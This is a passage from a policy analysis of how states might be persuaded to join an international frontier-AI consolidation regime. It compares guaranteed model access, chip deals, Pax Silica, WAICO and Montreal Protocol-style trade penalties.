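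The order came days after Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) proposed that Canada seek legal assurances that its companies would face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion by nationality. If Washington refused, he thought Canada should at least ask to get frontier models before other allies.

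Some apparent responses to the order were under way before it. The Commission had already proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, which would support European data centres and cloud companies. Canada's $2.3 billion AI strategy, which includes a national supercomputer, dates from 4 June, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The order strengthened the argument for these plans, but the clearest changes that followed were Anthropic's new commitments to Washington and, much later, ENISA's limited access, neither of which gave an outside government any rights.

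The cut-off did Europe little immediate harm. AI Frontiers explains that European companies could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Fable, or to cheaper models that were good enough for most work. European governments had also not yet built American models deeply into their services. Under a consolidation regime with a single frontier project, governments would have no other frontier provider to switch to, and they might have relied on that project for years before a cut-off.

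AI Frontiers suggests that Europe host more of the computers American companies need, which could make its access to their models more reliable. There is demand for such capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre owned by xAI, a competitor. A company with many of its machines in Europe would lobby its government hard against an order that endangered them. The government could still issue the order, however, and Europe would first have to overcome high energy prices and slow planning.

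### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Buyers of reactor fuel also worry that foreign suppliers could cut them off, so the IAEA keeps a reserve for them. Its fuel bank is at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan and holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Once made into fuel rods, this is enough to fill the core of one large reactor. The IAEA took delivery of the uranium in late 2019.

The bank cost its donors $150 million, which covers the uranium and about 20 years of operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pledged the first $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The United States gave almost as much, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed the rest. Kazakhstan also provides the site. The country is landlocked, so the IAEA signed agreements with Russia and China to let the uranium cross their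 territory.

A state can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- An exceptional disruption has interrupted its fuel supply, and it cannot buy fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

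The buyer pays the market price in advance, so the IAEA can replace the stock. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the used fuel or pass either on without the IAEA's consent. If the conditions are met, the agency's director general can approve the sale without asking the country that cut off the original supply.

No state is known to have bought from the bank. The market for reactor fuel may work well enough that the bank is unnecessary, or suppliers may see less point in cutting off a customer that can buy elsewhere. The bank is also weak evidence on whether a guarantee can persuade states to give up a programme, because states do not have to give one up to use it. Some developing countries suspected that suppliers wanted to talk them out of enriching uranium, and the IAEA's board confirmed that buyers would keep any right to make their own fuel.

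### What an AI reserve could hold

A reserve for AI could hold computing capacity, model weights or both. A state that normally uses models hosted in the United States might need both if it were cut off, since weights are useless without enough chips to run them. Its access could also rest on a legal right without a reserve.

Chips are expensive to keep idle. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the fuel bank's whole $150 million would have bought about 4,800 of them, with nothing left for a building or electricity, and newer chips would soon have outperformed them. Renting the chips out and reserving the right to reclaim them in an emergency would make more sense. Under the American rule of November 2026, the operator would also need to be careful about which companies it rented them to.

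Stored model weights become outdated faster than stored reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium barely changes over a human lifetime, and a reactor can use the same type of fuel for decades. A copy of Fable 5 stored in June 2026 would already be two versions behind, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a successor to Fable 5.1. A ministry could go on using an old model to summarise documents, but the model would become less useful for tasks that depend on keeping up with others, such as defending a network against attackers who have a newer one.

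The agent would therefore need a new deposit with each release. A leader planning a cut-off could stop making deposits, so missing one would have to count as a breach. If the penalty were the release of the previous model, the leader would have a reason to keep making deposits.

A release of weights would also be much more drastic than a release of fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel in a few years, and the buyer then needs more. A state that received weights could run and copy them indefinitely, even if the dispute ended the next week. Governments might therefore hesitate to order a release over an 18-day interruption. In a safer reserve, a neutral operator would keep the weights on computers it runs, offer the affected state hosted access, and end that access when normal service resumed. The state would then depend on the neutral operator instead of the leader, and the operator would be a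 target for spies.

A treaty right would not require any stock. Members could promise each other the same models as American companies, on the same day and with the same functions, and set a penalty for breaking the promise. But trade treaties usually let governments set aside their duties for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. Members might agree on a narrower exception that allowed a suspension of up to 30 days, with any extension needing the other members' approval. The suspension of Fable 5 would have fitted within that limit, but ENISA's wait of several months for Mythos 5 would have exceeded it if the right had covered new models.

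Members that could not promise access to the newest model could still guarantee access to an older one. The June order did not affect Claude Opus 4.8, and many users could fall back on it. The leader would have less reason to switch off a model whose dangers it had had months to study. The promise would be worth less to a state that could download a comparable model for free.

### Do open-weight models make the offer redundant?

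Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. No provider can monitor its use or switch it off. If such models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, a state has little reason to give up anything for guaranteed access to the closed ones. The gap was already fairly small in early 2025, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

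In June 2026, AI Frontiers described open models as "only months behind" the closed frontier, and Solicitors Journal found that they often overtake closed models several months after those appear. Axios reported at the end of the month that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best widely available model before Fable. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. These comparisons are rough, because two models can do equally well on one task and differ greatly on a harder one. Anthropic also chose its tests to show that the jailbreak was minor.

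If open models are six months behind, guaranteed access to the newest closed model gives a state capabilities six months before it could download them for free. That lead may be worth almost nothing for most office work, but it could matter a great deal to an agency that protects power stations, because attackers with a better model could find flaws before the agency did. A model held in escrow would lose its advantage after six months, because open models would have caught up.

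Open models' lag of a few months also depends on developers continuing to train and publish strong models, which a consolidation regime would stop its members from doing near the frontier. If developers outside the regime stopped too, open models would improve much more slowly while the project moved ahead, and access to the project's models would become more valuable. But if China stayed out and its companies kept publishing their best models, other states could get most of the benefit without joining, and the regime would have the least to offer them in the years when it most needed members.

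States that join may still want open models as insurance. If a state has its own chips and an open model slightly behind the frontier, being cut off by the leader means losing only the difference between that model and the leader's, so the state can more safely accept hosted access. A regime that stopped the release of new open models would gradually remove that insurance and would have to offer its members a stronger guarantee.

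## What have governments offered outside states since 2024, and who accepted?

Since 2024 the United States has offered other states chips, data centres and places in its supply chain, and China has offered developing countries help through a new international organisation. Both have used these offers to gain political support, customers for their companies or secure supplies, but neither has asked a state to give up frontier development in return. We can therefore learn a good deal from the offers about what states will do to get AI, but much less about whether they would agree to stop building it.

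### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has done more than most states to get American AI. Its main AI company, G42, used equipment from China's Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared it would pass technology to China. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement the companies worked out in consultation with the American and UAE governments.

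The United States made a much larger offer in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The US and the UAE announced a campus for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. They also reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Dawn's *US eases export restrictions on UAE* (2026).

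The chips were slow to reach the UAE. Ata, in *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*, reports that the United States approved the export of thousands of them in November 2025 and that the first batch had arrived by May 2026, a year after the agreement. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, as saying "We are not hedging" about his country's choice of American technology.

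In July 2026 the United States removed many of its remaining barriers to exports to the UAE. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies buy AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies operating in the country, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. The UAE also joined a group of close partners that face looser American controls on military goods. According to Freifeld, it is the group's only member outside the international export-control regimes.

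An unusual condition of the rule requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. They are the only Emirati companies on the approved list, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* attributes the change largely to Emirati help in the war. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Critics suspect another reason. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42, and he and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

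The United States kept asking the UAE for new concessions. The UAE had turned away from Chinese suppliers more than two years before the first chips for the campus arrived, and by then it had also promised huge investments in the United States. It may now let its leading AI company become American. The UAE had its own reasons to fight Iran, so the war should not be counted simply as another concession. Few other states have as much money and energy to bargain with, so the UAE is a poor guide to what a typical middle power would do.

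The deal's additional chips will also help Emirati institutions train their own models, such as the Falcon series. This raises M, the term in the participation condition for the value of the programme that the UAE would have to give up if it later joined a consolidation regime. Making G42 American would be a small step towards consolidation because it would bring the company under American law, but Washington's condition concerns who owns G42, not which models it may train.

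Most of the UAE-US AI campus has not been built. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the full plan, should start operating this year, and that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that a manager at Khazna, the company building the campus, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was on schedule. But hosting an ally's computers can make a state a target in that ally's wars. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and an Iranian military video named the new campus as a target in April. The UAE is now reportedly splitting the plan into smaller sites with underground facilities and air defences.

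### The AI Diffusion Rule

While the UAE was negotiating its own terms, the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. The figures below are approximate and refer to chips like Nvidia's H100.

| Group | Chips its members could buy |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | No national limit |
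| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | 50,000 per country up to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | None |

A company based in the middle group could also apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict security standards. This was the closest any government has come to Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, in which states would earn chips by regulating frontier AI, but the Diffusion Rule rewarded secure data centres and tighter export controls instead.

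The UAE, India and Singapore, all in the middle group, took offense at the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Before the rule, many countries in the group could buy as many chips as they could afford, so an offer to double their allowance looked to them like partial relief from a new penalty.

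The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. We therefore don't know how many governments would have signed security agreements to get more chips.

The rule was meant to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries, so it partly resembled a consolidation regime. But it worked by limiting what others could buy, and a government could have accepted every condition and still trained the best model its chips allowed. According to Mondaq, an older restriction still requires exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, even for use in a third country such as Malaysia.

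### Selling American AI as a package

The Trump administration preferred to sell AI technology to other states. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, data centres, models and applications to foreign buyers and helps them find finance. A state qualifies if it wants to buy and Washington trusts it. Of these offers, the programme is the most obvious attempt to win market share, because each package would commit a country to American suppliers for years.

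The department published its guidance only in March 2026, so there is little to judge the programme by. The Atlantic Council thinks foreign companies cannot join the groups that assemble packages, which makes the offer less attractive to governments that want work for their own industries. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring in companies from partner countries, but the March guidance did not mention it.

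### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) lists Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as the first countries to sign alongside the United States. Varghese's *Major move* reports that the UAE became the ninth signatory in January, after Qatar. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the members included the European Union, Kazakhstan and the Philippines by June. By September, 24 parties had signed.

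Washington seems to have chosen members mainly for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council points to South Korean and Japanese chip manufacturing, Australian minerals, Indian engineers, and Gulf energy and money. The Netherlands, home of ASML, at first declined repeated American invitations to sign, but The National listed it as a member in June. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

Pax Silica's members make and receive few binding commitments. The arrangement rests on a declaration rather than a treaty, as Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. The State Department also announced a $250 million fund in March. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI about the same amount every six days to rent a single data centre.

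The most concrete project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, about 70 miles north of Manila. The Philippines has signed the general declaration but not the framework agreement for the zone. Its investment board expects that agreement to be signed before the end of 2026. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a campaign against the plan, which critics say would damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. A government may want an offer even if it would harm some of its own citizens.

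Joining has not guaranteed access to American AI. Britain and Singapore were both founding signatories. Britain lost access to Anthropic's new models in June 2026, like everyone else, and the American chip rule of November 2026 still requires licences for many shipments to Singapore.

The coalition's purpose is also very different from a consolidation regime's. Jacob Helberg, the American official who created it, wants a competitive edge "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it." In June, 35 countries signed a related declaration on the opportunities of AI, and Helberg said its message was that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." A consolidation regime would need many of the same governments to accept a very severe restriction.

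On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains and to cooperate in enforcing their national rules. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text and describes five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks." WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. If the groups learn to stop chip smuggling and the theft of model weights, a future regime could use that experience. For now the signatories are protecting a lead in AI, and the declaration does not limit what they may train.

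### Promises in New Delhi and Kyoto

The agreement with the broadest support has required the least of its supporters. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which favours wider access to AI. It proposed voluntary measures, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of useful applications, but did not oblige anyone to supply chips or money. India gained prestige as the host, and the other governments could support the declaration without changing their plans.

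In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that ministers promised to give researchers more access to AI tools, data, computing infrastructure and laboratories. This access is closer to the help that poorer countries say they want, but like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise does not specify how much anyone will receive. It would also lead the countries that signed to do more AI research.

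### China's offer to the developing world

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. According to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, WAICO is meant to widen access to AI, harmonise technical standards and support open-source software.

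The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The full list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa (Supercar Blondie, *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, when there were 38 founding members, China became the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The organisation is still preparing for full operations, so members have received very little so far.

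China gets diplomatic support in return, and perhaps customers, since Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to members that adopt technical standards suited to Chinese products. Members don't have to limit their own AI development, and China says it wants to help them build more capacity. At the launch, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments that have endorsed this message would be hard to recruit for a regime in which a few countries controlled the only frontier project.

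### Taking both offers

Kazakhstan has accepted almost every offer. It was a member of Pax Silica by June 2026, signed the WAICO agreement in July and endorsed the Kyoto Vision in October. At the Shanghai launch, its president praised China's leadership. Indonesia joined WAICO and endorsed the Kyoto Vision but stayed out of Pax Silica, although it has large reserves of nickel and silica sand. It appears to have separate arrangements with American partners.

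States can join both coalitions because each asks for little. A government can sign a general declaration in Kyoto without breaking any promise it made in Shanghai. G42, however, had to choose a side because the United States was offering it advanced chips, which China might have obtained through the company. States will probably face the same choice whenever one side offers something it wants to keep from the other, and a consolidation regime's best inducements would be of that kind.

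That choice gives a state more to lose by joining. In the earlier example, a small state joined because an 80% chance of benefits worth 10 outweighed the 7 it would give up. Suppose the state also gets Chinese help worth 3, which it would lose by joining a regime led by the United States. It would then give up 10 by joining, so the regime must raise its offer from 10 to more than 12.5 to persuade it.

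A state may want more in return for joining if a rival power also makes it an offer, even if it could accept both. If Beijing already supplies good open models and trains local engineers, similar help from Washington adds less. Competition also tends to weaken the conditions each side can set, as it did with nuclear reactors. Neither Washington nor Beijing now asks for restraint, and if one started to, it could lose partners to the other unless both made the demand together.

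The United States and China can bid against each other only to a limited extent, because they offer different things. China is short of advanced chips and could not easily match the hundreds of thousands that the United States offered the UAE. It competes more strongly on cheap models, training and construction. A state that wants to host large data centres therefore has fewer alternatives to the American offer than one that mainly wants AI for its schools and hospitals.

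### Governments that want their own models

Some governments have accepted American partnerships while building models that would make them less dependent on those partnerships. South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, chose five teams of companies in 2025 to develop "sovereign" models that would perform nearly as well as the world's best, and gave them access to government-funded chips. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the programme, partly because Naver had used a component of a Chinese model. Guaranteed access to American models would not have met the programme's requirement for independently developed models either.

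India, another member, has subsidised computing power for companies that train models in Indian languages. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued at Davos in January 2026 that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters, much smaller than those at the frontier, could do about 95% of the work people need. India may want control over the AI it uses every day more than it wants to lead.

American officials have adjusted their offers to this demand. According to the Atlantic Council, Helberg said in February that AI exports should support other countries' ambitions for sovereign AI. The signatories of the San Francisco declaration promised to build "trusted capabilities across the participants." These offers encourage more states to acquire the skills and computers that a consolidation regime would later have to restrict, though they may well be good diplomacy.

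How much such a regime would require countries to give up depends on where it set its limit. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a 50-billion-parameter model, the size Vaishnaw described, on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is three times the limit of 10^24 that Hausenloy and colleagues and Scher and colleagues suggest, so India would have to give up even its modest ambitions. Under Forethought's limit of 10^27, the same training run would use 0.3% of what a country could do without permission.

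## Do offers work without penalties for those who stay outside?

Under most of the recent offers, a state that refused lost only what it had been offered. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, gave states more reason to join because it combined help for poorer members with a ban on trade with outsiders. Every country eventually joined. Members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and solvents, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Without the ban, an outsider could have benefited from their efforts without contributing, and also sold the chemicals they had given up.

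### The ban on trade with outsiders

Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members at the start of 1990. They also had to list products that contained these chemicals and then stop importing those from non-members. The current text, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4*, also bans exports to non-members from 1993. In the 1987 version, also published by UNEP, the export ban applied only to developing-country members. A non-member that made refrigerators with CFCs would therefore lose foreign customers, and one that bought its CFCs abroad would lose its suppliers.

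Members could exempt a non-member that reported its data and fully complied with the limits. A government could therefore avoid the penalty by cutting its use of the chemicals, even without signing.

The negotiators also considered a ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the members decided this was not feasible. A customs officer cannot easily tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

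### More time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to comply. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains that they needed time to find money and introduce alternatives. Developed countries stopped using nearly all CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, according to CSRwire's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*.

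China and India did not join the 1987 Montreal Protocol at first, partly because it promised no specific sum to help them. They used little of the chemicals it restricted per person, but their use could grow quickly. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told governments in London that June that existing members made and used over 90% of the chemicals, but two of the industrialising countries still outside had more than a third of the world's people. He said such countries needed incentives to skip CFCs as they developed.

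The London meeting responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, which would have $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties." This clause does not name China or India, but estimates in an earlier UNEP budget discussion were about $120 million for existing members and another $100–120 million if India, China, Brazil and others joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The United States agreed to pay a quarter of the total.

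UNEP's *Decision II/8* commits the fund to paying developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty. These could include converting a factory, buying a patent or retraining workers. If members could not reach consensus on the fund, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both donors and recipients, so the donors could not change the terms alone.

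Delegates from China and India left London promising to recommend the ozone treaty to their governments. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reports that India had spent days arguing over how developing countries would acquire the new technology. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the treaty's members raised the fund to $200 million at the same meeting that welcomed China's announcement.

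### Money, trade or cheap substitutes?

Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. But the import ban had taken effect only six months before that meeting, so the timing does not show whether the money or the ban persuaded them.

Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* draws on interviews with Chinese officials. It calls the fund China's dominant incentive, but also gives trade a large part. The chemical industry's ministry and the State Planning Commission opposed joining because they feared factory closures and slower growth. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join so that it could keep exporting them. The ministries that weighed the costs and benefits were preoccupied with trade, but they agreed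 that China should not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial help. China imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, so the coming export ban would have hurt it.

Barrett gives more weight to the trade restrictions than Zhao and Ortolano do. He reviewed existing treaties and found that very few got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway. Those few all included penalties in areas other than the problem itself, such as trade restrictions.

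Other scholars emphasise that CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap to replace. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argue that the early cuts looked much like what countries would have done out of self-interest. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that the American government expected large net benefits from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them.

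China's later behaviour suggests that substitutes matter. The members added methyl bromide, a pesticide, to the treaty in 1992, but China did not ratify the change until 2003. Zhao and Ortolano trace the delay to a lack of commercially viable alternatives for Chinese farmers. China held out even though this made it ineligible for most of the money that would have helped it test alternatives.

Under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals reduced what a state gave up by joining, a fund paid for much of what remained, and a ban on trade with non-members made staying out more expensive. Members lost little by imposing the ban, because they were about to stop buying and selling the chemicals anyway. A ban on selling AI chips would cost members much more, because they would lose customers for a product they still wanted to make.

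The fund did not always keep its promises. Zhao and Ortolano report that in December 1994 it was nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and that some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, complained that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. But recipients had some leverage, because donors needed them to keep cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1996 China said it would meet its obligations if it received enough money and technology. The fund later began paying China for whole sectors, such as halons, in yearly installments as China met its targets. By the time developing countries froze their CFC use in 1999, the fund had paid out about $900 million.

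### Nordhaus's climate clubs

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable penalty for staying out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether a tariff could have made such a treaty work. Under his proposal, club members charge their own polluters at least an agreed price per ton of carbon dioxide. They also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the carbon emitted in making them.

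Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries. Each region joins if doing so raises its income after subtracting climate damage, tariffs and the cost of cutting emissions. A computer starts with some set of members and lets random groups of regions join or leave whenever the group as a whole would gain. It stops when it can find no group that would gain by switching. Nordhaus ran this for four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from 0% to 10%.

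| Carbon price members must charge | Without a tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | No region joins | All 15 join at low rates, around 2–3% |
| $50 | No region joins | 13 join at 6% |
| $100 | No region joins | Some stay out even at 10% |

In one example, other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion.

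The tariff stops working at a carbon price of $100 a ton because joining becomes more expensive while the tariff does no more harm than before. A country with a tenth of the world economy bears roughly a tenth of the damage from its emissions. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide, the country would choose a carbon price of about $2.50, and joining would raise that to $25. If a ton does $100 of damage, joining would raise the price from about $10 to $100. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's equations, costs rise with the square of the price, so joining is 16 times as expensive. The American loss of $8.2 billion would then grow to about $131 billion, far more than the $52 billion difference that the 4% tariff makes to American trade.

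A consolidation regime that closed national programmes would demand a lot of its members, so it would be more like Nordhaus's club with a $100 target carbon price than the one with a $25 target. A penalty that gets states to adopt common safety standards might be much too small to make them give up frontier AI. Demanding more could even achieve less, as it did in Nordhaus's model at middling tariffs. There, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions stayed out and the few members could do little to punish them.

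Nordhaus leaves payments between countries out of the model because he worries that members would keep forming new majorities to take a larger share, though he allows that very poor countries might need different terms. The model therefore shows that a penalty can work without an offer, but not how much smaller the penalty could be if the club also paid states to join.

### If outsiders can retaliate

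Nordhaus's results assume that no country retaliates against the climate club's tariffs. He proposes changing international trade law to allow these tariffs and prohibit retaliation. He warns that linking climate policy to trade like this could endanger the open trading system.

This assumption matters a great deal in his American example, because most of what the United States gains by joining, $36.7 billion a year, comes from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If retaliation cancelled that gain, the advantage of joining would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. If retaliation also cost each member more than a further $7.4 billion, the United States would do better to stay out.

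Retaliation would also make the club's members less willing to punish anyone. Nordhaus chose tariffs because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, whereas many other sanctions, such as a chip ban, hurt both sides.

### Trade penalties in proposals for AI

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a system closer to the Montreal Protocol. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states whose laws and enforcement met them. Certified states would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting chips and other specialised inputs to those states, and the organisation could make both kinds of restriction a condition of certification. Because the organisation would certify states instead of companies, each government would have a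 reason to discipline its own developers.

The import ban would be easiest to enforce for products that contain AI, such as robots or software. A car that engineers designed with help from an uncertified model would be much harder to identify, like the circuit boards that the Montreal Protocol's members gave up trying to restrict. Certification would also not cover military AI, which makes it easier for states to accept but would let a state keep the programme its rivals fear most.

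Scher and colleagues go further in their draft agreement to halt superintelligence. Members would deny non-members chips and chipmaking equipment, and could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans and disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed." The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all others, with sanctions for some that hold out. This is plausible, since few governments could manage without access to either economy. But the plan depends on the two main rivals agreeing first.

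The draft's chip ban serves much the same purpose as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Either could adopt the Montreal Protocol's exemption for states that comply without joining. A government that could not sign for domestic reasons might then keep buying chips if it closed its frontier projects and admitted inspectors. Forethought's test of "good standing" would work similarly.

Some proposals would have middle powers begin without the United States or China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Andrea Miotti and others, 2025) describes a coalition whose members would restrict trade with countries outside it. The pressure to join would grow with each new member until the superpowers joined too.

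Such a coalition would be weakest at the start. In Nordhaus's model, a club with few members imposes only a small penalty, because outsiders can still trade with everyone else. A few suppliers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML, could do more damage than their size suggests. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and their penalties would fall on American companies that are among the chip industry's main customers. These countries would probably find it easier to use their exports to bargain for a place in an American project than to stop the project.

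### Would penalties encourage self-sufficiency?

A state that cannot import chips has a strong reason to make its own, as China has tried to do under American export controls. India developed its own nuclear industry during the decades when it could not buy most foreign nuclear technology.

This weakens the penalty over time. In the earlier example, a penalty of 20 was just enough to bring a rival in, because joining was worth 118 and staying outside was worth 110. If the rival builds chip factories that halve the penalty to 10, joining is worth only 108, so it would leave. Its own programme may also be worth more because it no longer depends on foreign chips, which would make the rival even harder to bring back.

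Supporters of chip controls can reply that very few countries could build such an industry, and that even those would need years. An agreement that included every major supplier of chipmaking equipment would slow them further. A temporary penalty could also be enough if the danger is greatest in the next few years. But a regime that has to last for decades would need to give states enough reason to stay after the penalty has faded.

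The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by letting outsiders buy technology that replaced or recycled the banned chemicals. It discouraged only the export of technology for making and using those chemicals. An AI regime could similarly let outsiders use hosted models for medicine or education while denying them the chips to train their own. Access to hosted models would give them less reason to build an independent industry. However, it would be a poor substitute for that industry if a state wanted military AI or feared being cut off.

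### Is an offer backed by threats coercive?

The AI Diffusion Rule offended several governments by restricting purchases they had been free to make. A government that joined a regime to escape such a restriction might comply grudgingly, or try to leave when its leaders changed.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure as well, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A state therefore could not cancel its membership of an AI regime merely because others had threatened to stop selling it chips, though it would have a much stronger case if they had threatened to bomb its data centres.

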